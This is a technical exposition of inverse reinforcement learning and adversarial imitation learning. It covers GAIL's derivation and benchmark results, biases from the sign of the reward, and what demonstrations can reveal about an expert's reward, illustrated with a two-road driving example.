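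$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi_E(a \mid s)$$

The reward $r(s,a) = \ln \pi_E(a \mid s)$ reproduces the policy of any expert who gives every action some probability, in any environment. With this reward, $V(s) = 0$ and $Q(s,a) = \ln \pi_E(a \mid s)$ satisfy the soft Bellman equations, because $\ln \sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s) = \ln 1 = 0$, and the resulting policy is exactly $\pi_E$. For the driver who turns right two times out of three, the reward is −0.41 for turning right and −1.10 for turning left. It fits the driver's choices as well as a reward that slightly favors being on road R.

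A weighted sum of hand-made features usually cannot express such a reward, but a large network that takes both states and actions as input can. Finn and colleagues avoided this particular case by letting the action affect the cost only through a fixed penalty on motor torque. But the inputs included the gripper's position and velocity, so a network could still learn to recognise the demonstrated movement instead of its purpose. They also tried to learn costs directly from image pixels, but found the problem too underdetermined for this to work.

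The form of the reward network can even determine the behaviour by itself. Many simulated tasks end early, for example when a walking robot falls over, and most software treats the reward after that as zero. Gleave and Toyer point out that some networks can only produce rewards of one sign. If every reward is positive, the robot learns to stay upright as long as possible, whatever the demonstrations contained. If every reward is negative, it does best to end the task quickly. They recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length. Finn and colleagues' robot trials were of this kind, each lasting 100 steps.

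This ambiguity had practical effects in the pouring experiment. For a new cup position, the robot did far better when it learned the cost and the controller together than when it reused a fixed cost. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned cost is accurate only near the paths the robot has sampled. They report that none of the earlier sampling methods they tested learned a cost that was accurate more widely on such tasks. One of the original arguments for inferring a reward was that it would transfer better than a policy, but for their hardest tasks, Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the learned policy and discarding the cost.

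## Generative adversarial imitation learning (2016)

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a learner that will keep only the policy should look for a cost function. The search took a lot of computation, and researchers often judged IRL algorithms by the resulting policies anyway. Ho and Ermon worked out which policy results from running reinforcement learning on the cost function that IRL finds, then designed an algorithm, GAIL, that looks for such a policy directly.

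### A penalty on cost functions

Ho and Ermon start from maximum causal entropy IRL, but use no features, so every state-action pair can have any cost. With so much freedom, a cost function can fit the accidents of a small dataset. They therefore subtract a penalty $\psi(c)$, which the designer chooses:

$$\max_{c} \; \left[ \min_{\pi} \big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] - H(\pi) \big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c] - \psi(c) \right]$$

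Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]$ is the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$, and $H$ is the causal entropy. The inner minimum is the best score any policy can reach under $c$. The outer maximum selects a cost function that is low for the expert and high for other policies. Reinforcement learning on that cost then gives the final policy.

The penalty has to be convex, which means that the penalty on a weighted average of two cost functions is never higher than the same weighted average of their penalties. This requirement is mild, and Ng and Russell's L1 penalty meets it. Ho and Ermon note that the penalties in guided cost learning do too.

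### Solving for the policy first

Ho and Ermon then describe each policy by its occupancy measure $\rho$. The expected cost is $\sum \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a)$, which is linear in $\rho$. Occupancy measures form a convex set because they are the solutions of the linear flow equations in Syed and colleagues' linear program. Syed and colleagues had shown that each occupancy measure belongs to a single policy, at least in the states that the policy visits. Ho and Ermon also prove that causal entropy is strictly concave in $\rho$, so at most one occupancy measure can achieve the best score under a given cost.

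The whole problem now fits into one function:

$$L(\rho, c) = \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)\big)\, c(s,a) - H(\rho) - \psi(c)$$

IRL chooses $c$ to make the minimum of $L$ over $\rho$ as large as possible, and reinforcement learning then finds the $\rho$ that reaches this minimum. Since $L$ is convex in $\rho$ and concave in $c$, a minimax theorem guarantees that we can swap the maximum and the minimum. Maximising over $c$ first leaves a problem about the policy alone:

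$$\min_{\pi} \; \psi^*(\rho_{\pi} - \rho_E) - H(\pi), \qquad \text{where} \quad \psi^*(x) = \max_{c} \Big[ \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) - \psi(c) \Big]$$

Many cost functions may solve the IRL problem, so the reward remains ambiguous. The paper's central result is that reinforcement learning on any of these cost functions leads to the same policy.

The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$. Suppose an opponent chooses a cost function $c$ to maximize the learner's expected cost minus the expert's, less a penalty $\psi(c)$. The maximum is the value of $\psi^*$, which the learner tries to keep small.

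Compared with the expert who turns right two times out of three in the two-road example, a learner who turns each way half the time makes 1.5 more discounted visits to L and 1.5 fewer to R. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared costs, the opponent does best with a cost of 1.5 on L and −1.5 on R. This adds 4.5 to the learner's cost relative to the expert's, and the penalty is 2.25, which leaves the opponent a net gain of 2.25. That is half the squared distance between the two sets of discounted visit counts, so the learner would minimise squared distance under this penalty.

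### Older methods as special cases

If $\psi$ is constant, it does not penalize large costs. The opponent could then choose costs that make its gain from even the smallest mismatch arbitrarily large, so the learner must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. In this case IRL is the dual of a matching problem whose constraints require the learner to visit every state-action pair as often as the expert does. The dual replaces each constraint with a penalty for violating it. These penalties are the costs, which are Lagrange multipliers like the reward weights in the maximum-entropy methods. Ho and Ermon describe IRL algorithms that solve a planning problem after every update as a slow way of adjusting these multipliers.

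Exact matching is impractical in a large environment because it requires one constraint for every state-action pair. Most pairs never occur in the demonstrations, so the learner would also have to avoid them merely because data are scarce.

The apprenticeship methods correspond to a penalty of zero for cost functions in some class and infinity for all others. The conjugate is then the learner's largest excess cost over the expert within that class:

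| Allowed cost functions | What the learner minimises, apart from the entropy term | Method |
|---|---|---|
| All | Any mismatch forbidden | Maximum causal entropy with a feature for every pair |
| Weighted sums of features, with weights of length at most 1 | Distance between feature expectations | Abbeel and Ng |
| Weighted sums with non-negative weights that add up to 1 | Largest excess cost on a single feature | Syed and Schapire, and the later linear program |

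The original apprenticeship methods had no entropy term, but its influence disappears if the allowed costs are large enough.

The table also shows how apprenticeship learning can fail. In the earlier example with four roads, no weighted sum of "fast" and "safe" distinguishes the learner from the expert, so the opponent's profit is zero and the learner has no reason to change. Ho and Ermon had already trained large neural-network policies with these restricted classes of cost functions in an earlier paper with Jayesh Gupta. They now wanted a penalty that allowed far more cost functions without requiring an exact match.

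### Deriving the adversarial penalty

The penalty they chose allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, and charges for it according to the expert's visits:

$$\psi_{\text{GA}}(c) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a) \big[ -c(s,a) - \ln(1 - e^{c(s,a)}) \big]$$

The formula looks arbitrary until we write each cost as $c = \ln D$, where $D$ is a number between 0 and 1. The fee per expert visit becomes $-\ln D - \ln(1-D)$. It is lowest at $D = 0.5$, and it grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. Substituting it into the definition of the conjugate gives

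$$\sum_{s,a} (\rho_{\pi} - \rho_E) \ln D + \sum_{s,a} \rho_E \big[ \ln D + \ln(1-D) \big] = \sum_{s,a} \big[ \rho_{\pi} \ln D + \rho_E \ln(1-D) \big]$$

The terms $\rho_E \ln D$ cancel. What remains is the score of a classifier that sees state-action pairs from both sources and estimates the probability $D$ that a pair came from the learner. The score is highest for a classifier that gives high values to the learner's pairs and low values to the expert's. To find the best classifier, we set the derivative $\rho_{\pi}/D - \rho_E/(1-D)$ to zero, which gives

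$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{\pi}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi}(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)}$$

With this $D$, the score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. The divergence compares each occupancy measure with the average of the two and is zero only when they are identical. Ho and Ermon give the entropy term a coefficient $\lambda$, so GAIL minimises this divergence minus $\lambda H(\pi)$.

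The same contest is the basis of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, one network generates samples, such as images, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the generator is the policy and the samples are state-action pairs. Apprenticeship learning already contained part of this idea, since Abbeel and Ng's weights acted as a classifier that separated the expert from the learner's earlier policies.

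### The algorithm

GAIL uses one neural network for the policy and another for the discriminator. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator by a gradient step, so that $D$ rises on the learner's pairs and falls on the expert's.
3. Treat $\ln D$ as the cost, and estimate for each recorded action the total discounted cost that followed it.
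4. Make cheap actions more probable and expensive ones less probable, while limiting how much the policy may change.

Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why the last two steps need reinforcement learning. In an ordinary GAN, the gradient passes through the discriminator straight into the generator. In GAIL, the environment lies between the policy and the states it reaches, and the learner has no differentiable formula for the environment. The learner therefore has to try actions to find out where they lead, though it does not need the transition probabilities.

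The limit in step 4 comes from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. TRPO bounds the average relative entropy between the old and new action probabilities in the states the learner visited.

The two-road example shows why the limit is useful. The expert again turns right two times out of three. The best discriminator gives the same value to a turn and to every later step on that road, so all 10 discounted steps of a trip have the same cost:

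| Learner's share of right turns | $D$ for right | $D$ for left | Cheaper trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.60 | Right, by 3.4 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.55 | Right, by 1.4 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0 | Left, by an unlimited amount |

For a learner that turns left and right equally often, turning right has the lower cost, $\ln 0.43$ compared with $\ln 0.60$. If the learner switched at once to the lowest-cost policy, it would always turn right, and after the next discriminator update the lowest-cost policy would be to always turn left. Small steps let it settle at turning right on two thirds of trips. Abbeel and Ng avoided such cycles by comparing the expert with all earlier policies, not only the latest one.

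At two thirds, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so every step has a cost of $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69. Like the constant rewards in Ng and Russell's cone, this cost gives a planner no basis for preferring either road.

The entropy term changes this slightly. With $\lambda = 1$, the learner would settle at about 64 per cent right turns, and the right-hand trip would still have a lower cost by about 0.58, compared with $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, in the maximum-entropy model. But the 0.58 difference shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$, which Ho and Ermon set to zero in all but one of their tasks.

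The derivation does not explain how GAIL can learn from small datasets. A discriminator with unlimited flexibility could memorise the demonstrations and give $D = 1$ to everything else. Because the learner almost never repeats a demonstrated state exactly in a continuous environment, it would then get the same cost whatever it did. GAIL can learn only because a network of limited size tends to give similar values to similar states. The Gaussian-process method has a similar bias towards smooth costs, but in GAIL the bias comes from the network and its training, not from $\psi_{\text{GA}}$.

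### Nine simulated tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, of which three were classic problems, including mountain car, and six used simulated robots. They trained the experts with TRPO on each task's true reward and kept about 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. The baselines were behavioural cloning and two of the apprenticeship methods from the table above. Ho and Ermon gave the apprenticeship methods the same amount of interaction with the environment as GAIL, and used the same network architecture for all the policies.

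The table shows the total reward for the smallest dataset in five of the robot tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Worst single feature | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
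| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

GAIL's most impressive result was on Humanoid, a robot with 17 controls and 376 measurements. GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never closed more than 60 per cent of the performance gap between a random policy and the expert, even with 240 demonstrations.

The exception was Reacher, where a simulated arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 and GAIL −67. A random policy scored −43 and the expert −4. An entropy coefficient of 0.001 improved GAIL's score to −32. With 11 demonstrations, the two methods scored about the same.

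Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always beat the other methods on the three classic tasks, but their table shows ties on one task and slightly higher scores for feature matching in several settings on the other two. They seem to have trained only one policy per setting for every robot except Reacher, so luck in training may explain why behavioral cloning scored 5,947 on Walker with 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 with 18.

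The sparse demonstrations also put cloning at a disadvantage. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that keeping only every twentieth step is meant to make the task harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on the full demonstrations.

GAIL used few demonstrations but a lot of simulation. Four demonstrations of Hopper contain about 200 state-action pairs, while the learner collected 25 million of its own. For Humanoid it collected 75 million. According to Ho and Ermon, TRPO needed a comparable amount to learn the tasks from the true reward, so GAIL removes the need to write down the reward but does not reduce the amount of simulation.

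### Guided cost learning as an adversarial network

Guided cost learning also alternates between fitting a cost and improving a policy. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that it is equivalent to a GAN with a special discriminator. In Ho and Ermon's convention, where $D$ is the probability that the sample came from the learner, this discriminator judges whole paths by the formula

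$$D(\zeta) = \frac{q(\zeta)}{q(\zeta) + \frac{1}{Z} e^{-c(\zeta)}}$$

Here $q(\zeta)$ is the probability that the learner's policy produces the path $\zeta$. The learner can calculate the part of $q$ that depends on its own actions, so the discriminator only has to learn the cost $c$ and the constant $Z$. The proof has three parts:

- The $Z$ that gives the best discriminator is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function.
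- With this $Z$, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the cost's parameters is the same as the gradient in maximum-entropy IRL.
- If the policy's loss is $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, it equals $c(\zeta) + \ln q(\zeta) + \ln Z$ on average. Minimising it therefore means seeking low cost and high entropy, as the sampler in guided cost learning does.

Suppose this algorithm has finished learning from the driver who turns right two times out of three. The policy matches the driver, and $D$ is 0.5 for both paths, as in GAIL, so the discriminator can't distinguish the learner from the expert. But $e^{-c}/Z$ must equal 2/3 for the right-hand path and 1/3 for the left-hand one, so the costs still differ by $\ln 2$, which reflects the driver's preference for turning right. In the best discriminator, only the policy's probability changes during training, so the best cost does not depend on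 how good the policy is.

GAIL's discriminator does not represent the cost separately. Finn and colleagues conclude that the cost remains implicit and cannot be recovered, which is why users of GAIL discard the discriminator after training. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) also notes that Ho and Ermon, who were interested only in the policy, did not analyse the learned reward. Later adversarial methods represented the reward separately so that it could be recovered and reused.

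Finn and colleagues also argue that adversarial training can help even when a learner could fit the demonstrations directly. For example, drivers might pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A cloned policy that can represent only one steering angle plus some noise fits this data best by steering straight at the obstacle. A policy that minimises a learned cost can pick one side and stay there. It loses some of the variety in the drivers' behaviour, but every path it takes looks like one of theirs.

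### Rewards that are always positive

GAIL's cost $\ln D$ is always negative, so the equivalent reward, $-\ln D$, is always positive. This is harmless in Ho and Ermon's theory, where episodes never end, but it encourages the learner to prolong episodes in the many simulated tasks that can end early.

Kostrikov and colleagues show the problem in a small example. An expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The learner returns from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal. The best discriminator gives 0.5 to the step from 1 to 2, 1/3 to the step to the goal, and 1 to the step back. Using natural logarithms, the corresponding rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route has a discounted return of 1.78 and the route with the loop has 2.44, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as one the expert never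 takes.

This bias helps the learner in tasks where the goal is to stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator at 0.5 for every state and action, so it contained no information from demonstrations. On Hopper, the learner still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. Walker, Ant and Humanoid also end early when the robot falls over, so part of GAIL's advantage on these tasks in 2016 may have come from the sign of its reward. The sign can't explain all of GAIL's success, because GAIL also did well on HalfCheetah, which does not end early, and on the mountain car, where a good policy finishes quickly.

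The reward $\ln(1-D)$ is negative at every step, which biases the learner towards stopping early. The reward $\ln(1-D) - \ln D$ can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so most rewards are negative and the learner again benefits from stopping early.

The remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a separate state, in which the agent stays forever, and to let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert always reaches the goal quickly, this state is typical of the expert and gets a high reward. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, GAIL with its usual reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the version that learned a reward for the final state soon imitated them.

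The algorithm in the same paper needs about a tenth as much simulation as GAIL. It stores all the learner's past experience and reuses it to train both networks, whereas GAIL discards old samples after each update. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all earlier policies. In principle, importance weights should correct for this, but Kostrikov and colleagues omitted them and report that the algorithm still worked well.

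### Half a million trained agents

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Their results confirm the bias. On tasks with variable-length episodes, the always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives when the software ignored the final state, but this advantage disappeared when the discriminator learned a reward for that state.

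Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would significantly speed up learning. Orsini and colleagues found very little gain in most tasks, because the untrained discriminator quickly spoiled the cloned policy.

They also tested ways to keep the discriminator from fitting the demonstrations too closely. These made little difference on the four easiest tasks but mattered on Humanoid and on tasks with a simulated hand. Standard techniques, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, often worked as well as those designed for adversarial learning. Some discriminators without such safeguards worked best with a learning rate at least a hundred times lower than the policy's. GAIL cannot learn at all unless the cost is smooth, which may explain why these details matter so much.

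Orsini and colleagues' most important finding is that the best design choices depended on the source of the demonstrations. Most tests, including Ho and Ermon's, used trained programs as experts. On two tasks where people had controlled the simulated hand, smaller discriminators and stronger safeguards worked better, and it helped to hide the expert's actions from the discriminator. The best reward function was $\ln(1-D) - \ln D$ with trained programs as experts and GAIL's original $-\ln D$ with people.

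A possible reason is that the learner could not match the human demonstrators exactly, because they stopped when they thought they had finished, while the learner always had to act for 200 steps. A behaviour that the expert never shows adds only a limited amount to the divergence for GAIL's reward, which is bounded, but can make the divergence for the other reward infinite. This explanation is tentative because there were only two such tasks, but the result is a good reason to doubt rankings that come only from artificial experts.

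In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in a common set-up. Their main recommendation is to consider non-adversarial methods, partly because adversarial training is unstable.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues made further changes to GAIL so that it could learn from recordings of highway traffic and produce realistic simulated drivers for testing autonomous cars. They trained many cars at once with a shared policy, because each driver's behaviour affects the others. They also modified the learned reward by hand to include knowledge about driving, which reintroduced some of the reward design that imitation was supposed to replace.

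### How much data matching requires

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of how much data adversarial imitation needs when transitions are linear in $d$ features and episodes last $H$ steps. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's value, the learner needs at most on the order of $H^2 d/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^4 d^3/\varepsilon^2$ practice episodes. Doubling the episode length multiplies the first bound by four and the second by sixteen. Although these are only upper bounds, the difference between them resembles what Ho and Ermon found, that their method needed few demonstrations but much simulation.

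Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, improve the dependence on $\varepsilon$ for a modified problem. Their algorithm adds a quadratic penalty on the reward and a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as a cloned one. With $N$ demonstrations and $K$ practice episodes, its error is of order $1/N + 1/K$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as much data instead of four times, even if the expert acts at random. But the error in this theorem includes the two penalties, so a small error does not guarantee an equally small shortfall on the expert's true reward.

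Zhou and colleagues' comparison with other results also weakens the case against cloning. Ho and Ermon had argued that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, because its errors compound. A 2024 theorem by Dylan Foster and colleagues shows that for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the number of demonstrations cloning needs grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, without any practice. Zhou and colleagues conclude that nobody can claim practice is always necessary. These rates leave out task length and policy complexity, so we can't use them to tell which method would need less data on Humanoid.

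Even matching the experts' occupancy measure exactly can be inadequate when other agents are involved. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study experts in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour. An exact match is also in equilibrium if the experts visit every state, but the learned policy can be badly exploitable if they leave some states unvisited.

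Suppose two drivers always keep to their own side of the road because each knows that the other would not give way. The demonstrations never show either of them swerving, so a learner could visit every state as often as the expert does and still give way to a swerving car. The other driver would then gain by swerving. A lone driver in an unchanging environment who matches the expert's visits never reaches the states the expert didn't visit, so its policy there doesn't matter. With another driver on the road, the learner needs to know what the expert would have done in situations that never came up.

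## How much of the reward behaviour can reveal

GAIL avoids the ambiguity of rewards by returning only a policy, but an observer who wants the reward itself needs to know how much of it behaviour can reveal. Theorists usually set practical obstacles aside and assume that the observer has unlimited demonstrations and knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the rule by which the expert turns rewards into choices. The reward is identifiable up to some set of changes if the observer can narrow it down to rewards that differ only by those changes.

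### Potential shaping

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide a slow learner. The learner trains on the modified reward and then uses its policy on the original task, with varying results (Klassen, 2016, course slides of the same title). A carelessly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. For example, a robot that earns 1 for every step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping back may earn more by pacing back and forth than by going through the door.

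Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of bonus that never causes this problem. The designer picks a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns any number to each state, and adds

$$\gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along a whole path, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma \Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma \big[\gamma \Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2 \big[\gamma \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

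because every later term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. This is true whatever the transition probabilities are.

The paper also proves a converse, that any change to a reward other than potential shaping and a change of units may lead to a suboptimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the MDP.

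The theorem means that an observer cannot tell a reward from its shaped versions by watching behaviour. In the two-road example, one driver gets a reward of 1 for each step on road R. A potential of 10 on R and 0 elsewhere adds 9 to the reward for turning right and subtracts 1 from the reward for each step on R. A driver with this shaped reward gets 9 for the turn and nothing afterwards. Both drivers value the right-hand trip at 9, although the first is rewarded for being on R and the second only for turning onto it.

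### What an optimal expert leaves open

To count the unknowns at the junction, give each turn and each road its own reward. There are four numbers, $r_{\text{left}}$ and $r_{\text{right}}$ for the turns, and $r_L$ and $r_R$ for each step on the roads. If a driver who always turns right is acting optimally, then

$$r_{\text{right}} + 9r_R \;\ge\; r_{\text{left}} + 9r_L$$

This is Ng and Russell's optimality condition for rewards that may depend on the action. It does not fix any of the four numbers.

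Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the full set of rewards that fit an optimal expert. They assume that the expert sometimes takes every optimal action, so an action the expert never takes must be worse. An observer can then build any fitting reward in two steps:

1. Choose any function $\Psi$ of the state to serve as the value function.
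2. Give each of the expert's actions an expected reward of exactly $\Psi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')]$, and every other action any smaller amount.

The free choice of $\Psi$ corresponds to potential shaping. The smaller amounts can also be chosen freely, so the observer can't tell a slight preference from an overwhelming one.

### An expert who chooses at random, but not blindly

A causal-entropy expert reveals more, because the frequency of each action shows how much better it is than the alternatives. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much more. Under the soft Bellman equations, the expert takes each action with probability $e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$. Taking logarithms and writing out $Q$ gives

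$$\ln \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

which rearranges to

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The policy and the value function together therefore determine the reward. But the observer sees only the policy, and any function $v$ of the state can take the place of $V$. To check this, define a reward by the same formula with an arbitrary $v$, and substitute it into the soft Bellman equation for the value of a state:

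$$\ln \sum_a e^{\,r(s,a) + \gamma \mathbb{E}[v(s')]} = \ln \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{v(s)} = v(s)$$

The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ solves the equations for this reward. These equations have only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so $v$ is the value function, and the expert's policy is the one the reward produces.

The last two terms of the formula are potential shaping with $\Phi = -v$. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is $\ln \pi$, which only restates the policy. If the expert gives randomness a weight other than 1, that weight multiplies $\ln \pi$. Cao and colleagues assume the observer knows this weight.

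With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ unknown numbers. The policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent facts about them, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one value per state. At the junction there are four unknown rewards and one informative fact, the odds of a right turn, because a driver who is already on a road has nothing to decide. For the driver who turns right two times out of three,

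$$r_{\text{right}} + 9r_R - r_{\text{left}} - 9r_L = \ln 2$$

The other three degrees of freedom are the values of A, L and R. Here are three choices of those values, and the rewards that follow from them:

| $v$ at (A, L, R) | Turn left | Turn right | Each step on L | Each step on R | What the driver would care about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1.10 | −0.41 | 0 | 0 | turning right |
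| (1.10, 0, 0.77) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.077 | being on R |
| (0, 0, −10) | −1.10 | 8.59 | 0 | −1 | turning right, despite disliking R |

All three drivers turn right two times out of three.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite MDPs to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. With the starting distribution and transition probabilities fixed, the reward can still vary by potential shaping and at state-action pairs that the expert has no chance of visiting.

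### What other kinds of data leave open

Skalse and colleagues extended the analysis to other sources of information about rewards, such as people's comparisons of two recorded paths. They let the reward depend on the next state as well, which creates another ambiguity. If an action has several possible outcomes, reward can move from one outcome to another without changing the action's average reward. This is "redistribution" in the table. "Noisy" means that the person comparing the paths is Boltzmann-rational, and so makes mistakes less often when the difference in total reward is larger.

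| Unlimited data from one environment | What the data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy expert | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy expert | Potential shaping, redistribution and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
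| Total reward of every complete path | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Shaping with equal potential at every start, and unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of path fragments | Impossible transitions only |
| Error-free comparisons of path fragments | At least the units and impossible transitions, and in some environments everything except which rewards are larger and which are zero |

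Noisy comparisons determine more than error-free ones because the error rate shows the size of a difference, while an error-free answer shows only its direction. The driver's occasional left turns are informative in the same way. This advantage disappears if the person's mistakes follow a different rule, or if the observer cannot repeat each comparison often enough to measure the error rate.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for the intended purpose. Skalse and colleagues show that every source in the table except error-free comparisons of fragments is sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the original environment. For example, always turning right is the best policy under each of the three rewards for the driver above.

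Error-free comparisons can fail to identify the better choice when outcomes are random. In the earlier choice between a safe payment of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of 4 and −4, an observer who knows only the order of the payments can't tell whether the prize is 4 or 40. With the larger prize, the gamble would be worth 18 on average instead of 0, and the learner would choose it.

Combining two sources of data about the reward helps when each determines something the other leaves open. But most sources have similar gaps when all the data come from one environment.

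### Harmless at one junction, misleading at the next

Suppose roadworks swap the two roads, so that turning right now leads to L and turning left leads to R. The three rewards from the earlier table no longer agree:

| Reward | Right turns before | Right turns after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Likes turning right | 67% | 67% |
| Likes being on R | 67% | 33% |
| Likes turning right, dislikes R | 67% | over 99.9% |

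This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which holds for all transition probabilities, because the bonus in that theorem depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The driver would get the bonus for arriving at R, whichever way they turned. Cao and colleagues' rewards depend only on the state and the action, so a bonus for arriving at R becomes a bonus for turning right. The two are the same at the original junction, but after the swap, turning right still earns the bonus even though it no longer leads to R.

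A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a driver who earns 1 for each step on R behaves the same way as one who earns 9 for turning right. Suppose turning left earns either driver 5. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the steps on R are worth only $0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 1$, so the first driver turns left, but the second still turns right.

Cao and colleagues relate the problem to the Lucas critique, a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People's decision rules change when a new policy changes their circumstances, so a model that reproduces their old decisions can't reliably predict the new ones unless it includes the rewards people actually face.

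Redistribution makes transfer even harder. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the reward may depend on the next state, then whatever average rewards we choose for the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function produces those averages and still fits the old environment perfectly. With a fair coin, the gamble with payments of $x$ and $-x$ is worth 0 on average whatever $x$ is, so $x$ cannot be inferred from behaviour. If the chance of winning rises to 60 per cent, the gamble is worth $0.2x$. This is 0.8 when $x$ is 4, which is less than the safe action, but 20 when $x$ is 100 and −20 when $x$ is −100.

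### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the expert cares only about states and not about actions. Two actions in the same state then have the same reward, and Cao and colleagues' formula gives

$$\ln \pi(a \mid s) - \ln \pi(b \mid s) = \gamma \Big( \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,b] \Big)$$

for any two actions $a$ and $b$. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when these equations determine $v$ up to a constant. In other words, no function of the state, apart from a constant, may have the same expected next value under all the actions available in each state.

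When actions have deterministic outcomes, you can easily check the condition by linking each pair of states that an agent could reach in one step from the same state. The reward is identifiable if and only if these links connect all the states, directly or through other states. The test also works for random outcomes if every state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Cao and colleagues derived the test partly to correct the 2018 paper on adversarial IRL, whose similar condition was imprecise about the actions.

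At the two-road junction, L and R are linked because both are one step from A. No driver ever arrives at A, so it isn't linked to either of them and its weight stays unknown. If the driver can also wait at A for one step and then choose again, A, L and R are all possible next states, so all three are linked.

Suppose a driver at this new junction waits a quarter of the time, turns left a quarter of the time and turns right half the time. With $w_L$ set to 0, the equations give $w_R = 0.077$ and $w_A = -1.39$. The junction's weight is so low because a causal-entropy driver values being able to choose again, and would wait about 77 per cent of the time if $w_A$ were 0.

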